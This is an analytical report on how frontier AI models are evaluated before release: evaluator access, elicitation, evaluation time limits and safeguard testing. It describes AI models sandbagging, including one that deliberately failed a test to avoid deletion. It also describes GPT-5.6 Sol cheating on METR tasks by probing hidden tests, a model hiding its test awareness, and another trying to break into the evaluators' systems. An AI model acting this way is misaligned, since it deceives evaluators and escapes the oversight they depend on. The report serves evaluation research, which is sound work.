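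On-site work suits documents and internal systems that would be risky to send elsewhere. After a three-week test of Anthropic's agent monitoring, METR (2026) shared its report with Anthropic but gave a redacted version to only some of its own staff. Restricting who sees the report limits leaks between companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes a related arrangement called a "clean team", whose members can see confidential information but have no part in their organisation's competitive decisions.

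Secure enclaves could hide the test questions from the provider and the weights from the evaluator. Charnock and colleagues expect that enclaves will have to become more efficient before companies can rely on them for very large computations. However, Appendix 4.2 of the Code already lists this kind of hardware, "as appropriate", as a way to protect unreleased parameters while a model is running. For now, OpenAI protects evaluators' questions more simply, by keeping no record of the test data where the evaluator needs this.

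None of these remedies saves much staff time, and enclaves could take more. Charnock and colleagues recommend standard procedures and a single contact person at the company. A provider could also build an evaluator interface once and reuse it for each model, which would take less time than negotiating and setting up access before every release.

Full white-box access by outsiders remained the least tested arrangement in late 2026. The embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI may have changed this, but the companies described the evaluators' access too generally to tell whether it includes activations or gradients. In a cautious first trial, the provider could run an evaluator's probe on its own servers during the tests and return only a score for each answer, without releasing any activations.

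## Elicitation: drawing out what the model can do

Testers with the right version of a model can still underestimate it if they word tasks badly, give it poor tools or stop it too soon. Appendix 3.2 of the Code therefore requires elicitation with "at least state-of-the-art techniques" that minimise under-elicitation and deception by the model, such as sandbagging. Its examples are fine-tuning the model and adjusting the computing budget, rate limits, scaffold, tools and prompts. Testers must at least match the elicitation skill of likely misusers and the way people will use the model.

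### The two matching tests applied to one case

Suppose a provider plans to sell a model inside a coding agent, a program that writes and runs software with little supervision. In one of the provider's risk scenarios, a criminal group with three competent programmers and €20,000 wants to break into company networks.

To match the group's skill, testers should assume that it will copy a public scaffold, spend weeks improving its prompts and, if the provider sells fine-tuning, train the model on hacking examples. At €40 per attempt, the group could spend its whole budget on 500 attempts at one target, so testers who try each task 10 times have not matched it.

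To match the expected use, testers must give the model what the coding agent will give it, such as a command line, web search and several hours to work. They must also include features that the provider is only considering, such as letting the agent start helper agents. If the provider knows of tools that people already use with similar models, and can't rule out their use with its own model, testers must include those too.

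Both tests set minimums, so testers must still use state-of-the-art techniques that this group could not manage.

Companies differ widely in how much they say about elicitation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies on how well their published frameworks justify their elicitation methods, including whether the methods match realistic attackers. OpenAI scored 90%, Anthropic and Microsoft 75%, and five companies 0%. These scores cover written commitments, so a company with a low score may elicit better than its framework suggests. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight companies' reported methods with Appendix 3.2. The methods it lists include flexible token limits in cyber tests and results over five attempts in tests for biological and other weapons.

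### From fixing bugs to fine-tuning

Testers normally begin with failures unrelated to the model's ability. If 10 of 100 tasks are broken and the model solves 45, it scores 45% even though it solved half of the 90 solvable tasks. OpenAI found that one of its older research tests contained problems that couldn't be solved under the test conditions, and has since revised that group of tests. Refusals lower scores in the same way, as GPT-5.4's result on the know-how test showed.

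The next step is to improve the prompts. In the sandbagging experiment by Taylor and colleagues, changing the system prompt raised one model's score on a set of hacking tasks by 8 percentage points. But unrelated prompts raised some models' scores as much as sensible ones did, and different models responded to different prompts. Testers therefore have to try many prompts, and they should choose among them using separate practice tasks, because the prompt that scores best on the test itself may have done so only by chance.

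Testers then build the scaffold and choose the tools. A scaffold might have the model plan, act, check the result and try again, or have several copies criticise each other's work. According to *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), research suggests that elicitation techniques can improve performance as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. That range covers scaffolds, tools, prompts and other methods together, so it does not show how much a scaffold adds alone.

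Small details of the scaffold can also affect a model's score. Taylor and colleagues trained a model to hide its hacking ability when its tool descriptions used the usual four-space indentation. With two spaces, its score rose by 13 points. An ordinary model would probably be less sensitive, but the example shows why testers should vary the format before attributing a low score to the model.

A larger computing budget per attempt lets the model reason for longer and take more steps. How much this improves the score depends on the task and the starting budget, so OpenAI plots many GPT-5.6 scores against reasoning effort or the number of tokens the model writes. For ExploitGym, a test in which the model tries to turn 869 known software flaws into working attacks, OpenAI plotted these curves for time limits of two and six hours. In a more open-ended test against widely used software, GPT-5.6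 Sol researched for several days and found credible flaws but did not produce a complete working attack.

Repeated attempts can turn a rare success into a likely one. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a task on each attempt, it has about a 64% chance of solving it at least once in 20 independent attempts (1 − 0.95²⁰).

This calculation does not work for an average over different tasks. Suppose a model always solves one of 20 tasks and never solves the other 19. Its average is also 5%, but after 20 attempts at each task it will have solved only one. Testers therefore need to report both the average and the share of tasks that the model solved at least once. The security company Irregular did this for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reports that, on 11 long hacking scenarios, the model succeeded in 28% of attempts on average and solved seven scenarios at least once.

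Counting the best of many attempts is fair when a misuser could make that many attempts, recognise the success and lose little from the failures. Someone looking for a flaw in downloaded software can run each attack on their own computer and see at once whether it works. On a live network, however, one failed attack may alert the defenders. A novice who receives 20 laboratory protocols usually can't tell which is correct, and testing each one could take weeks. In those cases, the average success rate is a better guide, or testers can have the model choose its best answer and grade only that one. For a test of attacks on web applications, OpenAI used the average single-attempt result over three runs, partly because defenders can detect large numbers of attempts more easily.

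Fine-tuning usually comes last because it takes the most work and can change the model in other ways. Taylor and colleagues fine-tuned models repeatedly on one correct solution and kept the version that improved most. This raised the hacking score of the model with the tool-format trigger by about 35 points, far more than the 13 points the red team had hidden, so some of the gain must have come from something other than undoing the sandbagging. Two honest models also improved by 10 points on other tests. On tic-tac-toe, most models reached nearly 100%, but the opponent always played the same way, so they could win by copying the moves in the example. Testers should discount gains that come from teaching the model the answer in this way.

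### Checking for ability that the tests missed

Testers can look for remaining under-elicitation by reading run transcripts. They might find that a tool kept returning errors, that the model ran out of tokens just before finishing, or that it gave up on a task it had nearly solved. These are good reasons to fix the setup and run the task again.

Transcripts are worse at showing whether a model failed deliberately. In the experiment by Taylor and colleagues, an AI agent that read transcripts accused an honest model of sandbagging. The agent cited, among other things, nonsensical arithmetic and an accuracy of 49.9%, which it took as an attempt to look neither weak nor strong.

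Performance curves can show whether testers stopped too soon. Suppose a model scores 20% with a budget of 1 million tokens, 28% with 2 million, 36% with 4 million and 44% with 8 million. Each doubling adds 8 points, with no sign of levelling off. If the provider's risk tier starts at 50%, one more doubling could put the model in that tier. The provider should either do that run or assume the model would reach the tier. A flat curve is more reassuring, but only for the scaffold and prompts tested.

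Testers can also practise on a model with a planted ability, such as one that performs well only when the prompt contains a password. Suppose the model scores 40% without the password and 70% with it. If testers raise its score to 61% without using the password, they have recovered 21 of the 30 hidden percentage points, or 70% of the gap. A team that recovers little of the gap has little reason to trust the low scores it gets on other models. Taylor and colleagues have released their models, so other evaluators can run this check, though real sandbagging may be harder to undo.

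Even after all this, OpenAI calls its capability results for GPT-5.6 a lower bound, because better prompts, fine-tuning, longer runs or a different scaffold might reveal more capability.

### Experiments on sandbagging

AISI found in 2025 that models could sometimes sandbag when told to, but it had no evidence that any had tried to do so spontaneously, according to the law firm CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026). The think tank IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a more worrying case, in which a model that had not been told to preserve itself worked out every correct answer and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion. This case shows that a model can sandbag for a reason of its own, but not how often it would do so in ordinary tests.

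The experiment by Taylor and colleagues, from AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested whether evaluators could detect it. The red team made two sandbaggers, Cedar and Oak, by training a 70-billion-parameter model to imitate a weaker, 8-billion-parameter one. Cedar did so on many kinds of tasks, and Oak only on hacking tasks. The blue team could compare every model with the honest small model. It gave these estimates of the chance that each model was sandbagging, first without and then with permission to train the models:

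| Model | What it really was | Without training | With training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cedar | Sandbagger on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger on hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest small model, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

After the first phase, the blue team wrote that Cedar was the only model anyone should deploy. Cedar had learned to copy a real weak model, so its mistakes looked honest. In an earlier trial with simpler sandbaggers, the blue team caught one of the two by spotting obviously intentional mistakes. It did not accuse any of the honest models of sandbagging, but those models had no odd habits at that stage.

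The team's confidence estimates in the table are probably too high, since the rules rewarded high estimates for sandbaggers. Some of the errors in the second phase came from a lack of time. The team had 80 person-hours and did not manage to train Oak on a hacking task or train Yew at all. Training Oak afterwards produced the large gain described above, which would probably have exposed it as a sandbagger.

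The demonstration had to come from the same kind of task as the test. Training on other tasks helped with Cedar but not with Oak, and training the models not to refuse had no effect on either. This requirement limits the method for frontier models. Taylor and colleagues took their demonstrations from a stronger model, but the most capable model has no stronger one to draw on. Human experts would have to write the demonstrations, and some dangerous tasks have no known solution.

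Even so, Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training as a short-term measure, and signatories have a good reason to follow the advice under Appendix 3.2. The evidence comes from only ten models and one blue team, and both sandbaggers in the main game were versions of the same Llama model. The red team also trained the models directly to sandbag, so the blue team could not catch them planning it in their chains of thought.

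A tester might run the check when a model scores lower than its predecessor. GPT-5.6 scored slightly below GPT-5.5 on two biology tests, which OpenAI thought might be due to noise on tests that the models had nearly mastered. When scores on some biology tests fell again with GPT-6.2 Astra, the blogger thezvi worried in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the model might be sandbagging. Noise seems more likely for small drops, but a tester could fine-tune the model on a correct answer and see whether its score jumps.

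### METR's measurements of GPT-5.6 Sol

Some models raise their scores by cheating, which can make an evaluation as hard to interpret as sandbagging does. METR had this problem in June 2026 when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's "50% time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a human, not how long the model runs (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

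METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to learn about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

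METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, and METR endorsed none of the estimates as a robust measurement. For comparison, METR had estimated a time horizon of 162 minutes for an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes.

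Each method makes a different assumption about what would have happened if the model had not cheated. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, so the result may be too low. Counting it as success assumes that the model could have, and gives a result of 270 hours, far beyond what the tasks can reliably measure. Leaving out the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several long tasks, which are the most informative for a model this capable.

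METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks and could not fully automate AI research. But it based this on the long-term trend in AI and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, so its conclusion about risk depended partly on OpenAI's own tests.

A tester who finds cheating should ideally close the loophole and run the task again. Clearer instructions may also help, since METR thinks the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of tasks affect how often models cheat. Neither remedy helps if the tester doesn't notice the cheating. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model AISI checked had attempted to cheat in its hacking tests. When AISI asked about these attempts, the models described them as wrong less than half the time. The models also often did not mention the cheating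 in their chains of thought.

AISI therefore uses an AI monitor to search the transcripts and also has people review them. A configuration mistake had made one test impossible to complete, and the model taking it ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage.

### Evaluation awareness

Models increasingly recognise that they are being tested, but a model can suspect a test without changing what it does. Anthropic has tried to measure how often this awareness affects behaviour. An investigator with interpretability tools examined the model's internals, and a judge scored each transcript. The model's awareness shaped a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

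Those figures appear in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong forum post by cheema (2026), who objects that Anthropic says little about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. That is a serious gap, because readers can't work out from the 43% how far to correct the test results.

Models may also not disclose this awareness. IAPS reports that in AISI's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. But it disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%, so a tester who searched only for explicit remarks would have missed most of it. Apollo Research (2026) expects such problems to become harder to detect as models get better at concealing them.

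A model can behave worse when it suspects it is being tested. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that reasoned a lot about how they were being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models even if they misstated the rate of misbehaviour.

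When a model behaves differently because it suspects a test, more elicitation can partly solve the problem for capabilities. Fine-tuning the model on correct answers, if testers have them, pushes it to perform well whether or not it suspects a test. This doesn't work for propensities, because testers who train a model to be honest and then measure its honesty learn about the trained version, not the one customers will use. Telling the model that a situation is real doesn't help much either, because the model may not believe it.

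Testers need more realistic tests to measure propensities. OpenAI takes past conversations with users and has the new model write the next reply. In this setup, GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no signs of reasoning about being tested, whereas it often did so in tests with impossible coding tasks. However, ordinary conversations rarely contain the opportunities for serious harm that evaluators most want to study. Testers with access to a model's activations could also try to weaken its internal signs of awareness that it is being tested and see whether its behaviour changes, though this might also affect the model in other ways.

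After investigating Mythos 5's attack on a real software project, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues advised evaluators to treat harmful actions as important evidence even when the model reasons that everything is simulated (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing it was in a simulation. Good behaviour deserves less weight when a model suspects a test, because the model may be trying to pass.

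### When the measured ceiling is too high

Testers can also make a model look more dangerous than it would be in practice. A professional team with a custom scaffold, an unlimited budget and a fine-tuned model may get results that no criminal group could match. AISI notes that malicious actors differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and the computing power they can afford, and it uses elicitation experiments to estimate what different kinds of actors could achieve.

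High test scores may also fail to carry over to real targets. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 96.7% of OpenAI's internal hacking challenges but only 19 of the 197 challenges that Irregular set using current commercial software and hardware. thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* describes a trial of Mythos 5.2 in which most of the participating experts said they could not have finished their task in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days. The model clearly saved the experts time, but no report from the trials so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

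Testers should still use the strongest elicitation techniques, even if only experts can use them today. The Code defines elicitation as work that helps measure the full range of abilities "that can likely be attained", and a free tool may include those techniques next year. Testers should report two scores, one for the methods that the relevant misusers could use and one for the best methods available.

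Suppose the criminal group's methods give the model in the coding agent a score of 35%, the best methods give it 55%, and the next risk tier starts at 50%. The Code does not specify which score should determine the tier. It is safer to treat the tier as reached unless the provider can show that the group can't close the gap before the next assessment. If the provider uses the higher score, it could reasonably add a smaller margin for under-elicitation, since the best methods already reduce that uncertainty.

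For loss of control, the provider has less reason to discount the higher score. The harm would come from the model's own actions, so a criminal's limited budget or skill would not constrain it. The provider may also run thousands of copies of the model with powerful internal tools, so testers need to match that use as well as customers' use.

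## Setting how long the evaluation lasts

Good elicitation takes time because repairing broken tasks, trying another scaffold and repeating long runs can each add days. A tester who gets the model a week before release has to skip most of this work. Appendix 3.4 of the Code therefore requires signatories to give evaluation teams enough time.

### What the clause requires

Samwald and colleagues define the duty as "time to competently design and/or adapt, debug, execute, and analyse the model evaluations". The time needed depends on the systemic risk, the evaluation method and how new the method is. As an example, they say "at least 20 business days" is "appropriate" for most risks and evaluation methods. That is four working weeks, or 28 calendar days if there are no holidays.

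The listed activities matter as much as the amount of time, so a provider that leaves enough time to run the tests, but none to fix faulty tasks or read the transcripts, has not met the duty.

The example can be read as a minimum in practice or as an illustration. Charnock and colleagues read it as a minimum, writing that the Code requires at least 20 business days for most evaluations. The best argument for their reading is that the glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary". If the word has that meaning here, at least 20 business days are necessary for most risks and methods, and anything shorter needs a special reason.

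On the other side, the sentence begins with "For example", which suggests that the period is flexible. The drafters set firm deadlines elsewhere. For instance, a signatory must confirm its safety framework at least two weeks before placing the model on the market and give the AI Office access to it within five business days of confirming it. The clause on time contains no such deadline. It also ties the period to the risk and the method, which would be pointless if the same period applied to every evaluation. The recitals on proportionality and efficiency also support flexibility.

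The figure of 20 business days is probably an example, but a signatory would need a good reason to allow less. A provider that gives its testers 10 days for an ordinary evaluation should be able to say which part of the work took less time than usual. Reusing a question set that the same team ran on the last three models might be a good enough reason, because the team has nothing to design and little to debug.

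The example also covers only "most" risks and methods, so 20 business days can be too few. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) notes that Google's manipulation tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro included a behavioural study with human participants and an ethics review. A team that has to get ethical approval, recruit volunteers and follow them over several conversations may need months. The provider could not use the 20-day example to justify cutting such a study short.

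### How the figure entered the text

The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) called for "enough time" but gave no number of days. It suggested a possible performance indicator based on engineering hours instead. A signatory's hours on elicitation would average 75% of the hours on its largest internal non-safety project for the highest risk tiers, and 33% for lower tiers. Industry objected that fixed percentages would lock in current methods and discourage automation, and the drafters later dropped them along with the other indicators.

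To save time, the second draft would also have required Signatories to design and test their evaluations, and tell evaluators what to expect, before the final training run began. Appendix 3.4 has no such rule, though it would have allowed much more evaluation in the 20 days.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, written for a hypothetical developer, is based mainly on the third draft, from March 2025. In it, the developer promises enough time to design, debug, execute and analyse evaluations, in proportion to the size of the risk, the complexity of the method and the stability of the model, but gives no number of days. The drafters may therefore have added the figure only in the last round, between March and July 2025, although METR could also have left it out.

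Unlike METR's version, the final clause also allows time to "adapt" evaluations as well as design them, and it takes the method's novelty into account. These additions can justify a shorter period, because adapting an old test is quicker than designing a new one, or a longer period, because a new method usually needs more debugging.

### When the period starts and what counts towards it

The clause doesn't define when the period starts. A provider could count from the day it signs the contract, the day it creates the evaluator's account, or the day the evaluator completes its first successful run. Charnock and colleagues treat the period as time with the model, but the clause also covers design, some of which a team can do in advance.

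It is probably fairest to start counting on the first day the team has a working model, the information it needs and enough computing power, because debugging and running the tests depend on all three. If the account doesn't work for three days, or the system prompt arrives a week late, those days shouldn't count. Thorough preparation may justify a shorter period, but the provider should explain this instead of counting preparation time as part of the evaluation.

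The evaluation also has to end early enough for its results to inform the release decision, which they can hardly do if the evaluator reports on Friday evening and the launch is on Monday morning.

Time spent on early checkpoints should count in part. Signatories can reuse earlier work that is still appropriate, so a team can reuse tasks it designed and debugged on an early checkpoint. It can reuse the scores only if later training has not materially changed the ability being tested. OpenAI gave outside testers of GPT-5.5 both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates, which lets testers prepare on the early versions and take their measurements on the final ones. But a provider can't reach 20 days by adding up the lighter checks it ran during training, because those checks don't have to meet the standards in Appendix 3.

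Several risks can share the same four weeks if each has its own team and computing power. The clause refers to "the systemic risk" in the singular, so the time has to be enough for each risk. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 on biology, Irregular tested it on hacking and Apollo Research tested it for scheming, and none of them had to wait for another to finish. But if one team of five people has to cover both hacking and loss of control in 20 business days, it effectively has 10 days for each.

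### A worked schedule

Suppose an outside team plans to run 100 long hacking tasks eight times each, and each run takes 16 hours. That makes 800 runs and 12,800 machine-hours. With 50 machines running continuously, the runs take 256 hours, or just under 11 days.

If the team gets the model on a Monday, the plan might look like this:

| Business days | Calendar days | Work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1–5 | 1–5 | Connect the model to its tools, adapt the tasks, do a small pilot and fix what breaks; start the main run at 5 p.m. on Friday |
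| 6–11 | 6–15 | Read transcripts as the runs finish |
| 12–15 | 16–21 | Main run ends on Tuesday at 9 a.m.; repeat failed runs and investigate suspicious results |
| 16–20 | 22–28 | Analyse the scores, compare them with the provider's, write the report and answer questions |

A fault found late could make the evaluation overrun, even though the plan seems to leave plenty of time and the machines run through the weekends. Suppose that on the Wednesday after the main run ends, a tester discovers that a tool has been cutting off every command after 60 seconds. The fault has affected nearly all the tasks, so the team fixes it that afternoon and restarts the whole run at 5 p.m. The repeat ends on the Sunday of the fourth week, two days after the last business day, with the results still to be analysed.

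With 100 machines, the repeat would take 128 hours and end early on Tuesday of the fourth week. The team would have four business days left for analysis, which is tight but possible. The requirements for computing power and time therefore belong in the same clause. Appendix 3.4 requires enough computing power for long runs, parallel execution and re-runs.

Usage limits can cancel the benefit of adding machines. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta told Future of Life Institute that their outside testers had higher limits than ordinary customers but still had a cap. If the cap in this example allowed only 25 runs at once, the main run would take more than 21 days, however many machines the team owned. It would also take more than 21 days on 50 machines if the team doubled the number of runs per task to 16. That number is reasonable, since OpenAI ran 16 trials in its tests of GPT-5.5 on simulated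 networks.

A team that is short of time can cut the number of runs instead, but its results will be noisier. Running each task once would take only 32 hours on 50 machines. But if the model succeeds about half the time, the standard error from chance variation between runs would rise from about 1.8 percentage points to 5. A measured score of 45% would then be compatible with a true rate of 35% or 55% on the same tasks, and the provider's risk tier might well start in that range.

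More computing power doesn't help people read transcripts faster. At half an hour per transcript, 800 transcripts take 400 hours, or 10 business days for five people. The team could read a fifth of them in two days and have an AI monitor search the rest, but people would still have to check what the monitor found. Samwald and colleagues let a signatory rely on an outside evaluator's assurance that it has enough staff. They don't allow this for computing power, so the signatory has to check for itself that the computing budget is large enough.

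A change to the model can also disrupt the schedule. If the provider replaces the checkpoint after the main run, the team can rerun 20 of the 100 tasks on the new version and compare the results. Eight runs of each task would take 64 hours on 50 machines. This would catch only a large change, because at a success rate of about 50%, the difference between versions would have a standard error of almost 6 percentage points. If the scores clearly differ, or the provider knows that the new training concerned hacking, the team needs to start again, and the provider should extend the evaluation period.

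Anthropic did some of this checking itself for Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Future of Life Institute, outside organisations gave Anthropic summaries of their first findings. Anthropic then reproduced the findings and compared them with its own results for the early snapshots and the final version. This is a reasonable way to handle late changes, but it makes the last comparison depend on the provider's work.

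### How long outside evaluators have had

Most published figures come from the Future of Life Institute's surveys, which ask each company for the longest continuous access that any outside evaluator had before release. Companies choose from a few ranges, so an answer of "more than 2 weeks" means more than two weeks but at most three. Charnock and colleagues add figures for two Anthropic models. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* mentions only that METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview during a limited window in March 2026.

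| Model | Outside evaluators' time before release | Source | Did it reach 20 business days? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI o3 | Over 2 weeks, at most 3 | Future of Life Institute, July 2025 | No |
| GPT-5 | Over 2 weeks, at most 3 | Future of Life Institute, November 2025 | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Over 3 weeks, at most 5 | Future of Life Institute, November 2025 | Possibly |
| Grok-4 | Over 5 weeks | Future of Life Institute, November 2025 | Yes |
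| Claude Sonnet 4 | About 1 week | Charnock and colleagues, January 2026 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Less than 1 week for Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute | Charnock and colleagues, January 2026 | No |
| Claude Mythos Preview | A "limited time window" for METR | The Decoder, on a test in March 2026 | Unknown |
| GPT-5.5 | Over 2 weeks, at most 3 | Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | No |

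These figures favor the companies, because the surveys record only the longest access and other evaluators may have had much less. The figures are also hard to check. xAI reported the longest period by far but did not name Grok-4's evaluators, so none of those evaluators can publicly confirm it.

OpenAI's range stayed the same from o3 to GPT-5.5, even though the Code appeared in between. That does not prove a breach. OpenAI's evaluators had tested several earlier models and could adapt existing methods, and the Commission could not yet enforce the Act's duties when GPT-5.5 came out. But if no outside evaluator had more than three weeks, OpenAI would need to explain why each evaluation was an exception to "most".

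Figures for the companies' own teams are even scarcer, though Appendix 3.4 covers those teams too. The Institute's questions about testing before release concern only outside testers. In-house teams probably have the model for longer, since OpenAI reported that outside testing finished after it had deployed the model broadly within the company. But using a model to write code doesn't test whether it can help make a pathogen. An in-house biosecurity team could have months with early checkpoints but only a few days with the final one.

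For loss of control, it also matters whether outside evaluations end before internal deployment, because a model could cause harm inside the company before the evaluators finish. xAI reported that all outside tests of Grok-4 ended before broad internal deployment, so finishing the tests first is at least feasible.

METR lists the dates of its evaluation reports from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, but not how long it had access to each model. It would be much easier to see whether conditions were improving if the list also gave the number of business days of access and when the final checkpoint arrived.

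### What a short window costs

Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators given one to three weeks can often find only the obvious problems. In that time, evaluators can try basic prompts, do some red-teaming and run public benchmarks, but they usually can't design a new test, build a scaffold for the model or repeat failed runs. Charnock and colleagues assume that the number of staff stays the same, so a longer window means more hours of expert work. Doubling the window would help a provider less if it had to share the same evaluators with another company.

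Apollo Research found low rates of deception in Claude Sonnet 4.5 but was concerned that the model might be behaving well because it recognised the tests. To resolve this, evaluators might need to rewrite the scenarios, compare transcripts or look at the model's internals, and doing all of that in less than a week would be hard.

The sandbagging exercise described earlier also provides some experimental evidence. The blue team had the right method and the necessary access, but it ran out of time before it could do the training that would probably have exposed one of the sandbaggers.

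More time does not fix every weak measurement. METR estimated that Mythos Preview had a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The Decoder attributes the difficulty of measuring this to the limits of METR's test methods. Running the same tasks for another two weeks would probably not have narrowed the interval much. METR needed longer and harder tasks, which evaluators ideally write before they get access to the model.

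A short evaluation window can also hurt providers. Charnock and colleagues point out that extra time reduces false alarms. A tester who sees one surprising success on the last afternoon has no time to check whether the model solved the task or exploited a bug, and a careful provider may then have to add unnecessary safeguards.

### Arguments against a fixed minimum

The most obvious objection to a 28-day evaluation is that it would delay the release. METR published its report on GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025 and its report on o3 and o4-mini 48 days later, on 16 April. If releases are that close together, a 28-day evaluation takes up more than half the time between them. But it need not add four weeks to the schedule, because much of it can run alongside other work, such as testing safeguards and preparing the launch. A model that is similarly safe to an earlier one needs no outside evaluation.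 The provider may have to wait when a model is much more capable than earlier ones, but waiting is also easiest to justify for those releases.

Charnock and colleagues also point out that developers often keep changing a model until shortly before release, so the version that evaluators receive 20 business days earlier may differ too much from the final one. This is a good reason not to spend the whole period on one early checkpoint. A provider could instead give evaluators 10 business days to prepare on a near-final version and 10 with the frozen model. On 100 machines, the 800 runs in the worked example would take from Monday morning to Saturday afternoon, leaving a full week for analysis. The provider would have to stop changing the model two weeks before the evaluators reported.

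Automation may also make 20 days look excessive. AI agents can already run tests, sort transcripts and write some of the code that connects a model to its tools. If a team can do in six days what once took 20, the provider could reasonably cite the recital on efficiency to argue for a shorter period. The provider would have to show that the faster evaluation was as good, perhaps by comparing its results with those of a slower one on an earlier model.

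But better models also make testing slower. As models become able to work for longer, old tests stop being informative and evaluators need longer tasks. Some evaluations also include steps that automation can't speed up, such as waiting for volunteers to change their minds or for cells to grow in a laboratory. A fixed number of days will therefore be too long for some methods and too short for others, which is a good reason to treat it as a starting point and adjust it for the method.

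The shortage of evaluators is a harder objection to answer. METR did not directly evaluate GPT-5.5, which OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute was because of limited capacity and a longer-term project it was already working on with METR. In 2025, METR published six evaluation reports in partnership with developers. If each evaluation had taken 20 business days and METR had done them one after another, they would have taken 120 business days, or about half a working year. Requiring longer evaluations without training more evaluators could mean that fewer models are tested by outside evaluators.

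Standing access can help, because a team already inside the company can prepare between releases. Providers can also book evaluators earlier and pay for more computing power, so that experts spend fewer days waiting for runs to finish. If there still aren't enough evaluators, it seems better to give them the full period for the risks where the model is closest to a dangerous tier, and to shorten the work on risks where even simple tests show that the model is far below a dangerous tier.

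## Testing the safeguards that will ship

Testers remove a model's safeguards to find out what it can do, but customers will use it with the safeguards on. If the model is dangerous without them, the provider may still argue that it can be released because refusals, filters and account bans will stop criminals from using its dangerous abilities. Testing that argument requires a separate evaluation, in which testers try to get past the safeguards and record how long it takes.

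Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 show how much can depend on the result of a safeguard test. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 scores far above an older model, Opus 4.8, at skills such as writing exploits. Fable 5, the version for general use, scores about the same as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, because Opus 4.8 takes over when Fable's classifiers detect a hacking request. An attacker who got past those classifiers could have a much more capable hacking tool than Fable 5's scores suggest.

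### What Appendix 3.3 requires

Appendix 3.3 of the Code requires the breadth and depth of safeguard testing to match how far the release decision depends on each safeguard. A provider needs little evidence about its biology filters if its model fails even easy biology tasks, but a great deal if the model could coach a novice and only the filters prevent this.

Signatories must use at least state-of-the-art techniques, test under attack, and consider three things.

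- **Whether the safeguards work as planned.** This needs no attacker. On a deliberately hard set of examples, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6's monitoring system caught 94.8% of high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of high-risk cyber cases.
- **Whether anyone has got around them or switched them off.** The clause covers past failures too, so a provider that reuses a filter should take account of earlier breaks.
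- **How likely their effectiveness is to change.** Attackers share methods, and providers loosen filters that annoy honest customers. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 with strict cyber safeguards and said it would keep reducing their impact on harmless use.

Appendix 3.5 requires outside evaluators to conduct evaluations under all of Appendix 3. This most naturally means that they must test the safeguards as well as the model's abilities whenever the release depends on both.

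### Choosing the configuration and the attackers

Testers should mainly target the complete product that customers will get, including its filters, system prompt and account rules. One model name can cover several configurations. OpenAI added classifiers that read the model's activations to GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra but not to the smaller Luna, so a test of Sol is weak evidence about Luna. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a single model released with two levels of safeguards. A report that gives only the model's name therefore doesn't identify which safeguards were tested.

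Testers also benefit from configurations with weaker safeguards. They can develop an attack against an unprotected model, then add the safeguards one at a time to see which one stops it.

If people can download the model, they can run it without the provider's filters, so the test should concentrate on its refusal training. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies (2025) estimated that downloadable models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

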